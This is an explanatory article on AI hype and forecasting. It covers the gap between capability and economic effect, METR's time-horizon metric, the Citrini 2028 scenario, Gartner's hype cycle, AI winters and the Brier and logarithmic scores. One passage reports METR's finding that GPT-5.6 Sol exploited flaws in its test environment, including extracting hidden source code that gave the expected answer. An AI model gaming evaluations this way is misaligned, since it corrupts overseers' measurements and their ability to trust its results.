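# AI hype, claims of urgency and the fear of a "permanent underclass": how they differ from careful forecasts

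## Kinds of statement about the future of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that people do by thinking, such as writing, programming or recognising images. The best-known systems today are large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and then produce new text. OpenAI's ChatGPT made them familiar to the public in late 2022, and companies such as Anthropic and Google offer competing products. Many of these models also work as agents, which pursue a goal without a person directing each step. For example, an agent may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

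Company heads, investors, economists, safety researchers and sceptics publicly disagree about where AI is heading, and their claims range from probabilities tied to specific dates to sales talk. Hype usually means public claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. Many claims about AI also include the idea that time is short. Some people expect AI to soon reach a singularity, a point after which it improves itself so fast that ordinary prediction fails. Others warn of a "permanent underclass" of people without capital who lose their earning power to automation and can never regain it.

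A speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a claim about the future of AI is true, though listeners often sort such claims by who profits from them. A chip maker earns more when people expect a boom in chips, but the boom may come anyway, and a critic with nothing to sell can be wrong. It is still fair to ask who profits. A claim is motivated when what the speaker gains from people believing it shapes its content or strength, and knowing this is a reason to check it. How to check it depends on what kind of statement it is.

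### Reports, forecasts, scenarios and advice

A report describes what AI does now or has already done. For example, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use agents, estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Readers can ask how OpenAI chose the tasks and who judged success, but outsiders cannot rerun the measurement, so they have to take the result partly on trust.

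A forecast gives a date and a probability or range for an event that people can later check. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of the programming tasks that the best AI system would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her middle guess was tasks that take a human 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, which she could do because she had committed to specific numbers.

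A scenario is a detailed story of how things could go, which its author need not think probable. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, which describes a fast take-off in AI programming towards superhuman systems. Advice tells someone to act. For example, in the post that gave its success rates, OpenAI argued that the law should require AI laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development. Advice needs both a forecast and a judgment about the consequences of acting or not acting, so it can be sensible to insure a house even if the chance of a fire is only 5%.

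The same sentence can be a report, a forecast, a scenario or advice. "AI is replacing programmers" may mean that certain firms have dismissed certain programmers, which is a report. It may mean that most programmers will lose their jobs, which would be a forecast if it had a date and a number. If challenged, the speaker can say "I was describing what could happen", which makes the sentence a scenario. It is advice when said to a student choosing a degree. The English present tense allows all of these readings, so the evidence for the report (some dismissals) makes the prediction seem more credible without supporting it.

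Longer texts, even careful ones, also slide from measurement to forecast to advice. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The newsletter writer Zvi opened *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* with METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up. He then noted that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI without human help) less than a year away, wrote that "we are running out of time", and raised the option of stopping the laboratories. He called the extrapolation naive himself and listed ways it could fail, which is more than most writers do. Still, the extrapolation holds only if the acceleration continues, and stopping the laboratories makes sense only if the result would be bad and a halt is feasible. METR measured none of these things, and its estimate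 of the speed-up was itself uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times.

### Capability, adoption and economic effect

Statements about AI also differ in whether they concern capability, adoption or economic effect. Capability is what a system can do, usually as measured in tests. Adoption is who uses it, how often and for what. Economic effect is the change in output, wages or jobs. Someone who says "AI is moving fast" may have evidence for only one of these.

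OpenAI's post includes figures on both adoption and capability. The median researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up 62% on September. This shows very fast adoption, but among people who don't pay for the agents and who work alongside their developers. The success rates measure capability, which varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) and at 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Neither set of figures measures how much more research OpenAI produced, and OpenAI wrote that humans remain central to its research.

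Part of the gap between AI's capability and its economic effect arises because speeding up one task leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Suppose one task fills a fifth of an employee's week and AI makes it ten times as fast. The week's work now takes 82% of the old time, so output can rise by at most about 22%. Even if AI did the task instantly, the limit would be 25%. Whether the firm then sells more, cuts staff or shortens hours depends on its customers and managers, and tests of the model don't show which will happen.

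Adoption has its own obstacles. A firm has to buy the system, connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and check its work, and checking can use up the time saved. The result is also hard to measure. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes any measure based on time per task less reliable. An economic effect of a sort can also come before adoption, as when share prices fall because investors expect adoption that has not happened.

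### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Most evidence about capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every system. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, a benchmark is saturated and can no longer be used to determine which model is better. High scores can also mislead. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models beat people on a reading-comprehension test by 2018, when they were still useless for most work.

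A benchmark score also depends on the set-up. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments, but 62.7% with the organisers' neutral harness, the software that feeds a model the task and manages its memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports both figures and the organisers' warning that saturating the test does not prove a model has artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the breadth of human ability.

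METR's time horizon is an attempt to get past saturation by putting many tests on one scale: human working time. METR has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, and lives mainly on private philanthropy, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, which also describes how the resulting chart came to occupy investors well outside the field. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method. METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. Each model then tries each task around eight times. For each model, METR fits a curve that links the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

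ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · ln(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are numbers that METR estimates for the model. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. It is based on how long a human takes, not how long the model runs, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work unsupervised for 12 hours.

In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the horizons of successive models: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023); 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024); 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025); and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

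A 50% horizon doesn't show how long a task a model can do reliably. If an assistant fails at half its jobs without saying which, someone else has to check all of them. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which was roughly five times shorter in the original paper. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody has figures at 95% or 99%. The fitted curve gives a rough estimate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the curve's slope, b, is about 0.86, and the 95% horizon is about a thirtieth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 95% horizon of about half an hour. These figures are calculated from the curve's shape, not measured. Marcus is right about the level of the horizon, but his objection doesn't undermine the trend, since the 80% horizon has grown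 at a similar pace.

The tasks are also limited to software and closely related work that a computer can mark. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work: no other agents to coordinate with, few limits on resources, and little penalty for a wrong move. He also thinks METR's sample of human testers was small and skewed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a 2026 reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, suggests that problems with the testers affect the horizons more than their growth. An error in the human times as large as the spread between individual testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the reanalysis. One possible bias, that stronger testers did the harder tasks, remains untested and could change the doubling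 time.

METR's measurements become less reliable for the strongest models. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs some tasks the model cannot do, and the best models now solve most of the set. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66. In May 2026, METR put the next leader, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the METR page that holds the chart, cautions that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models, but he inferred that from Anthropic's internal capability index.

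In June, METR (2026) reported that the horizon it measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in pre-release testing depended heavily on how it counted cheating. The model had exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had run on its standard set-up. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, which still included the finding.

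*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure, updated METR's measurements on 20 November. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, while performance on tasks that require judgment lagged. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

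Company data suggest that AI agents may do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculated that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He puts benchmark-based estimates at 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled programmer who is new to the project, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. The rest is harder to explain, because OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks but reach 80% success only on tasks of around 15 minutes. That is roughly a tenfold drop in task length, compared with a fivefold drop in METR's tests.

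### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as a fictional memo from June 2028. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI agents, the workers stop spending, and loans to companies go bad. Unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. The preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and refers to "left tail risks", investors' term for bad and unlikely outcomes.

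The essay's figures were repeated without its label as a scenario. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) stated that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%" by June 2028, although the article used the word "may". The essay itself also moved towards advice. According to the outline in Askwho Casts AI, a newsletter that records essays as audio, it ends by returning the reader to February 2026 and presenting the scenario as a risk to prepare for. Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the reaction to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners even though the broadcast included notices that it was drama.

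Share prices fell the same week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a finance newsletter by Linas, reported falls of nearly 13% at IBM and 9% at the investment firm KKR. Investors could have reason to sell without mistaking the story for a forecast. A reader who newly gives a 5% chance to a 38% fall in the index should value it about 2% lower. But a 5% chance of the scenario would justify only a 5% fall in IBM's shares, even if the scenario made them worthless. Either some sellers gave the story far more weight than its preface did, or other news moved the shares.

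Fortune (2026) reported that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, responded to the essay with current economic data. Data from early 2026 can show that mass displacement had not begun by then, but not whether it will happen by 2028. Linas's objection bears more directly on the story's date. Linas argues that the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times as fast as in any historical precedent, while every force that normally cushions such a shock failed at once. This objection is about adoption and economic effects, so it holds even if AI agents become as capable as the essay assumes.

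## Hype and the hype cycle

### Definitions of hype

Whether the Citrini essay was hype depends on the definition. Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines hype as the misrepresentation and over-inflation of AI's capabilities and performance. This definition suits claims about present systems, so it largely excludes a story about 2028. Applying it also requires knowing what AI can do, which is often in dispute.

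*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines hype as any claim about AI's performance or capabilities that lacks support from sound experiments or mathematical theory, whether or not the claim is true. The experiments must be reproducible, the results must hold outside the original set-up, and the wording must be precise. "GPT-6 Astra solves ARC-AGI-3" fails this test because the model's score depended heavily on the harness. Applied strictly, though, the definition would make every forecast about future models hype, since nobody can run experiments on a model that doesn't exist yet.

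In its usual, looser sense, hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence. This definition works for both reports and forecasts, as long as they are judged by the evidence available at the time. For a forecast, that evidence includes past trends, and the speaker can stay within it by giving a range. Whether a forecast is hype therefore doesn't depend on whether it comes true. For example, it is hype to announce without reasons that AI will do most office work by 2030, but not to give that a 20% chance and explain the trend behind the number.

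People also use "hype" to mean the amount of attention a technology gets. An essay in the online magazine Tech Policy Press distinguishes the volume and energy of media coverage from exaggeration for the sake of promotion. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues, 2026) borrows the terms "semantic" hype for an exaggerated tone and "discursive" hype for a large wave of coverage. Either can occur without the other. For example, every newspaper might run a sober article about a new model, or a start-up might exaggerate in a brochure that almost nobody reads. Coverage is much easier to count than exaggeration, but a rise in coverage doesn't show that the claims are false.

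Exaggeration often comes in through single words. Placani's main example is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to things that lack them, as when OpenAI's then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, suggested in 2022 that large neural networks may be "slightly conscious". Another example is less clear. Health professionals compared answers from physicians and ChatGPT to 195 patients' questions and rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against under 5% of the physicians'. Placani objects that empathy involves sharing another person's feelings, which a chatbot doesn't do. But the professionals were rating written answers, so their ratings support the claim that ChatGPT's answers read as more empathetic, though not the claim that ChatGPT is more empathetic.

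*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) describes "glosslighting", in which a speaker uses an everyday word in a narrow technical sense, the audience hears the everyday meaning, and the speaker can retreat to the technical one if challenged. One of its examples is "reasoning". The researchers who popularised chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was really reasoning, yet the title of their paper stated that the method elicits reasoning. Glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive, and a misleading word doesn't show that a capability is missing. Researchers can measure whether the intermediate steps improve the answers, whatever they call them.

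### Deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the promises around AGI reach further into the future than ordinary hype. Ordinary hype is short-lived. It creates the impression that an opportunity will soon pass, investors hurry in, and the product soon arrives and succeeds or disappoints. Deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some vague point in the future, so there is no date by which the promise must be met.

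Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI hype starts from uncertainty about what the term means, when AGI would arrive, what people would use it for and who would gain. Each uncertainty protects the promise of AGI, since a disappointing product can always be presented as a step on the way. Speakers fill the gaps with vivid stories, which Belsunces Gonçalves calls "sociotechnical fictions" because audiences take them for science. Venture capital keeps the process going because its investors back companies that have no profits yet in the hope of enormous growth, so an enormous and distant promise suits them.

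Belsunces Gonçalves drew this account from statements and documents by leading AGI promoters. Such material can show how people talk about AGI and who benefits, but not whether AGI is feasible, and the paper largely assumes that it isn't. A promise that is hard to check deserves less weight, but the difficulty of checking it isn't evidence that it is false. Some sceptical claims are also hard to check. If AGI arrived, that would confirm the prediction that it will arrive one day and refute the prediction that it never will, but no period without AGI, however long, could settle either.

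Claims about the distant future usually imply something about the next few years, and a listener can ask what. Someone who expects AGI by 2032 should expect AI systems to do certain things by 2028 that they cannot do now. If the speaker can name those things, the claim can be partly checked. If no result in the next few years would change the speaker's mind, Belsunces Gonçalves's description fits.

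### How promises change what gets built

In 2006 Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente brought together research in the sociology of expectations. They described expectations as pictures of future technology that also help bring it about. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) quotes their phrase "wishful enactments of a desired future" and summarises the research that followed.

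Early in a technology's life there is little performance to measure, so people base their decisions largely on what they expect. When an engineer promises a result and a funder pays for it, the promise becomes a target the engineer has to meet. Other laboratories and firms hear of it and start to plan around the same future, which lets them coordinate without an agreement. Students choose the field, suppliers build equipment for it, and rival approaches lose staff and money. The early promise has therefore influenced which technology gets built before anyone can measure its performance.

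*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) traces how such a shared expectation formed around ChatGPT, using company websites, prominent technologists' blog posts and interviews, and *New York Times* articles. Bareis concludes that these privileged speakers and a media frenzy together produced the hype. Warnings can also direct money. Löffler and colleagues cite the suggestion that fear of quantum computers breaking today's encryption could steer funding towards new forms of encryption.

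Belief can help make some promises come true. If the main obstacle to better AI models is a shortage of computing power, investors who believe in the models can pay for the computers and so help make their prediction correct. If the obstacle is a missing idea, money may attract people to look for it but can't guarantee that they find it. A successful prediction is therefore weaker evidence of foresight when the person who made it also raised billions to bring it about. The reverse also happens, since a field that everyone expects to fail loses the money and people it would need to succeed.

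### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype about its target. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises his point that critics often hype a technology themselves, because its dangers look greater if it is more powerful.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, gives an example of a critic accepting hype. The American senator Jeff Merkley worried that emotion-recognition systems would help governments pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. The paper objects that these systems can't reliably read emotions at all. Merkley accepted the manufacturers' sales pitch, and a ban on this ground could help them sell the product to other buyers as something that works. His warning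 also left out the harm people suffer from the product's errors.

A Vice podcast featuring Vinsel extended the charge to talk of AI destroying humanity and suggested that people who spread such fears are often selling something. Today's AI warnings don't fit both parts of his definition equally well.

One way to test whether a warning depends on hype is to set aside the seller's claims and see whether it still has support. Merkley's warning has no support without them, but the warning that AI agents cheat in tests does, because METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in its test environment. The Citrini essay is a mixed case. Its fear of mass unemployment by 2028 relied on companies adopting AI agents at an unprecedented speed, which is close to what a company selling agents would like investors to believe. Warnings about far more capable future systems are harder to classify because they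 rest on a forecast, and the two sides disagree about whether that forecast is inflated. Calling such a warning criti-hype assumes that the sceptics are right.

Most strong warnings probably feed hype. A person who says that AI will soon do any job is also telling investors that AI will be worth a great deal. This effect doesn't depend on whether the warning is true, so listeners can't use it to judge which warnings to believe.

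Critics can also exaggerate without repeating sellers' claims. Löffler and colleagues use "alarmism" for statements that overstate risks and uncertainties. Sceptics can go beyond the evidence too, for example by citing the failures of a two-year-old model as if they described the best current one. Readers can guard against both by asking which system the speaker means, what it has done and when.

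### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known model of hype is the "hype cycle", which the technology consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. It plots expectations about a technology over time. A trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, gets people interested. Publicity then raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations", with some successes and more failures. Expectations fall into a "trough of disillusionment" as projects disappoint. On the "slope of enlightenment", early adopters begin to benefit and others learn how to use the technology. The technology reaches the "plateau of productivity" when it becomes mainstream.

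*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) presented the curve as a way to separate hype from reality and decide when to adopt a technology. The lesson for a business is not to buy a technology just because everyone is excited, or give up on it just because everyone is disappointed. This is sensible advice whether or not the curve is accurate, but a company that uses the curve to time its purchases is relying on technologies to follow it.

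The curve is hard to prove wrong. Gartner says technologies commonly take three to five years to complete it but some "fall off along the way", so a technology fits the model whether it recovers or disappears. The starting point is also unclear. If the curve began with ChatGPT in late 2022, generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) should reach the plateau between late 2025 and late 2027. But Goldman (2024), in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, notes that generative AI appeared in a Gartner hype cycle in 2020, and counting from then would put the plateau between 2023 and 2025.

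Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They tested Gartner's results for tidal power, solar panels and electricity generation from gasified coal against counts of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's approach and recommended that its analysts use a mathematical model to calculate a technology's position on the hype cycle. Three technologies from one sector are a small sample, and counts of news articles and searches measure attention, which bad news can raise as well as good.

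Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found inconsistencies in its reports. They thought the pattern of peak, disappointment and recovery was still worth studying within existing models of how technologies mature, though not necessarily using Gartner's curve. A study by Alkemade and Suurs, described by Shi and Herniman, did find signs of hype cycles in all three biofuel technologies it covered. It examined several thousand expectations expressed about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008.

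Some technologies roughly follow the hype cycle, but many don't. Wikipedia's article *Gartner hype cycle* reports an August 2024 estimate by *The Economist* that perhaps a fifth of technologies follow the full path, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never rise again. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half enter the trough, since the fifth that complete the cycle are the four in ten that recover. The curve looks more reliable in hindsight because people remember the internet's recovery and forget the technologies that vanished.

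Gartner has applied the curve to AI every year. In a June 2024 report quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, it placed generative AI past the peak and judged that in most cases it had "yet to deliver its anticipated business value". Gartner's 2025 hype cycle for AI put generative AI in the trough and AI agents at the peak. Its undated video *Understanding the Hype Cycle* also places generative AI in the trough, and attributes AI's unusually fast movement along the curve partly to the amount of investment.

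These placements describe expectations and business results, not technical capability. METR's 50% time horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, rose 18-fold between December 2024 and February 2026. Many business customers could still be disappointed during such a rise, but the "trough" did not mean that the technology had stopped improving.

### AI winters

AI had booms and collapses long before ChatGPT, and researchers call the periods when funding and interest fell sharply "AI winters". Promotion was part of the field from the start. According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 partly to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College.

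In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded him, presented the perceptron, a simple learning system loosely modelled on nerve cells. In the demonstration, an IBM computer learned after about 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Within about a year, the Navy hoped to have a version that could read and write, at a cost of $100,000. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical analysis of what simple perceptrons could not do. For example, a perceptron with one layer of adjustable connections can't learn to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. Funding for this line of research largely stopped for more than a decade.

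Most AI researchers by then worked on programs that manipulated symbols according to rules, and they made large promises too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Because Simon gave a date, people could check the claim, and by 1985 it was false.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His 1973 report found that no part of AI had produced the major impact that researchers had promised. One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that chooses among 10 options at each step has 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 10 billion after 10, so methods that solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems. The British government then withdrew support for AI research at all but a few universities. In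 the United States, the defence research agency DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition project at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year.

Money returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook also describes the AI industry's growth from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. But large sets of rules cost a lot to maintain and failed on cases their developers hadn't foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of these programs collapsed from 1987, as cheaper general-purpose machines could now do the same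 job.

The causes of these collapses differed. Lighthill pointed to a technical barrier that more money alone would not have removed. Many expert systems did useful work, but on narrower problems and at a higher cost than their buyers had expected. This history suggests that AI funding is likely to fall again if today's methods hit a comparable barrier or cost more to run than customers will pay, but it doesn't show that either will happen.

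*The mechanisms of AI hype and its planetary and social costs* (Markelius, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compares the current wave of hype with earlier ones and concludes that it is unmatched in magnitude, scale and costs. The size of the wave affects how much damage a collapse would do, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse is coming, because today's systems can also do far more than a perceptron or an expert system could.

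### Overrated and underrated at once

People can overrate and underrate the same technology. In 1958, the Navy had absurdly high expectations for the perceptron, a machine that could sort marked cards. But the researchers who later abandoned neural networks were too pessimistic, since today's language models are many-layered descendants of the perceptron. The futurist Roy Amara observed more generally that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This is a rule of thumb, and technologies that fail are exceptions.

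"AI" also covers many products and many claims. Sellers can overrate emotion recognition in the same year that careful forecasters underrate programming agents, as Cotra did in January 2026. Even for a single product, someone can think without contradiction that the public underestimates what agents can do and that investors overestimate how quickly companies will adopt them. This view is empty only if the speaker won't say which claims are too high and which are too low, because then any outcome will seem to confirm it.

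Share prices are a poor guide to which claims were wrong. According to another essay in Tech Policy Press, the NASDAQ, the American stock index dominated by technology companies, rose fivefold between 1995 and March 2000, then lost 78% of its value by late 2002, which left it about a tenth above its 1995 level. Many internet companies disappeared, but the internet kept working and its number of users kept growing. Part of the fall had nothing to do with the technology, since the US central bank had raised interest rates six times, which made risky investments less attractive.

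Share prices can collapse even when a technology does very well, because they depend on what investors expected. Suppose investors think a company's profits will grow by 50% a year for 10 years, and they value the company in proportion to its profits at the end. If they then learn that growth will be 30% a year, the value falls by 76%, even though profits will still grow almost 14-fold. A technology can also succeed while its makers' shares fall, if competition forces them to pass most of the gains on to customers.

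When technology shares dropped in August 2024, Goldman described it as generative AI being knocked off its pedestal, which would be painful but not a bad thing. The fall was evidence about investors' mood, whereas signs that the technology itself was failing would have included new models that scored no better on fresh tests, or customers who cancelled because the systems could not do the work. A fall in share prices can still slow down a technology that works, because training a new model takes a great deal of computing power, and companies that rely on investors to pay for it may have to build smaller models after a crash.

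## What makes a statement a forecast, and how forecasts are scored

A listener can compare a claim with the available evidence when someone makes it. To judge later whether it was right, the listener also needs to know exactly what the speaker predicted, and most public statements about AI leave out part of the prediction.

### The parts of a checkable forecast

A checkable forecast needs an event, a date, a probability or range, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the event happened. "AI will be able to do a lawyer's job by 2030" has a date, but two honest people could look at the same system in 2030 and disagree about whether the claim had come true. They would have much less to disagree about if the claim were "By the end of 2030, an AI system will pass the bar exam of every American state." But a system could pass those exams without being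 able to do a lawyer's job, so the more precise claim may not be what the speaker meant.

A prediction without a probability or a range may be impossible to check. Someone who says AI "may" or "could" replace lawyers by 2030 can't be wrong, because those words fit any chance above zero.

The last part is a baseline, a simple prediction that requires no special knowledge. For METR's 50% time horizon, the baseline could be the trend of doubling every seven months, or roughly 3.3-fold each year. A forecaster who predicts only that the horizon will be longer next year will almost certainly be right, but the trend already implies that.

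Even a careful forecast can leave open which measurement will be used to score it. METR's time horizon is the obvious way to check Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, but her middle guess was beyond what METR could reliably measure with its older tasks, and METR has since changed them.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

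Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. By the forecaster's own lights, the event happens with probability q, for a score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, for a score of p². The expected score is therefore:

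q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) depends only on the forecaster's belief, so the report cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when the report matches the belief and positive otherwise, so an honest report gets the best expected score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 after reporting 30% and 0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57 after reporting 90%.

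A scoring rule with this property is called "proper", and some rules that seem reasonable are not proper. If the score were the distance between p and o, without the square, someone who believes the probability is 30% would expect a score of 0.42 from reporting it honestly and a better score of 0.30 from reporting 0%. They would therefore have an incentive to report more certainty than they have.

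The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. A forecaster who gave 50% to the actual outcome loses one bit, and one who gave it 25% loses two. The person who believes 30% expects to lose 0.88 bits by saying 30% and 2.37 bits by saying 90%.

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998). Their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 10 bits, and a forecast of 0% would have an infinite score. The logarithmic score is therefore better at distinguishing forecasters who disagree about rare disasters.

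Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe, but exaggerating sometimes scores better. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance but says 90%. If the belief is accurate, the event will happen three times in ten, and each time the exaggerated forecast will score 0.01 against 0.49 for an honest one, where lower is better. A speaker who gains fame from a bold success and loses little from a failure may accept those odds.

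### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. Suppose AI companies announce 100 products and ship 30 of them on time. A forecaster who says "30%" for every product is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but the forecasts don't help a customer decide which products to wait for.

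This forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. (This is unrelated to a resolution criterion.) Suppose a better-informed forecaster gives a 10% chance to 50 of the products, of which 5 ship on time, and a 50% chance to the other 50, of which 25 do. The second forecaster is also calibrated, but scores 0.17.

The average Brier score splits into these parts:

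average score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Here b is the share of events that happened, 30% in the example, so b(1 − b) is 0.21. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often events given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b. The better-informed forecaster has a miscalibration of 0 and a resolution of 0.04, which gives 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

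Overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of good information. If the same forecaster sorts the products the same way but says 0% and 100% instead of 10% and 50%, miscalibration rises to 0.13 and the score becomes 0.30, which is worse than the score of the person who knew nothing about the products and said 30% every time.

One forecast is not enough to measure calibration, since a 70% forecast is consistent with either outcome. But a single prediction can still be scored if the speaker fixed its terms.

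### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025 an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about jobs. Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He also said that programmers would still have to specify the design and judge whether it was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

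Amodei's statement has a time window, from 10 June to 10 September 2025. It has no probability, although he gave one in the same talk, "70 or 80 percent", for a broader claim about AI over the next two to four years. It also has no resolution criterion. "We are not far from the world" suggests that he meant all code everywhere, while "what we are finding" could refer to his own company. The twelve-month part uses "may", so no outcome could refute it.

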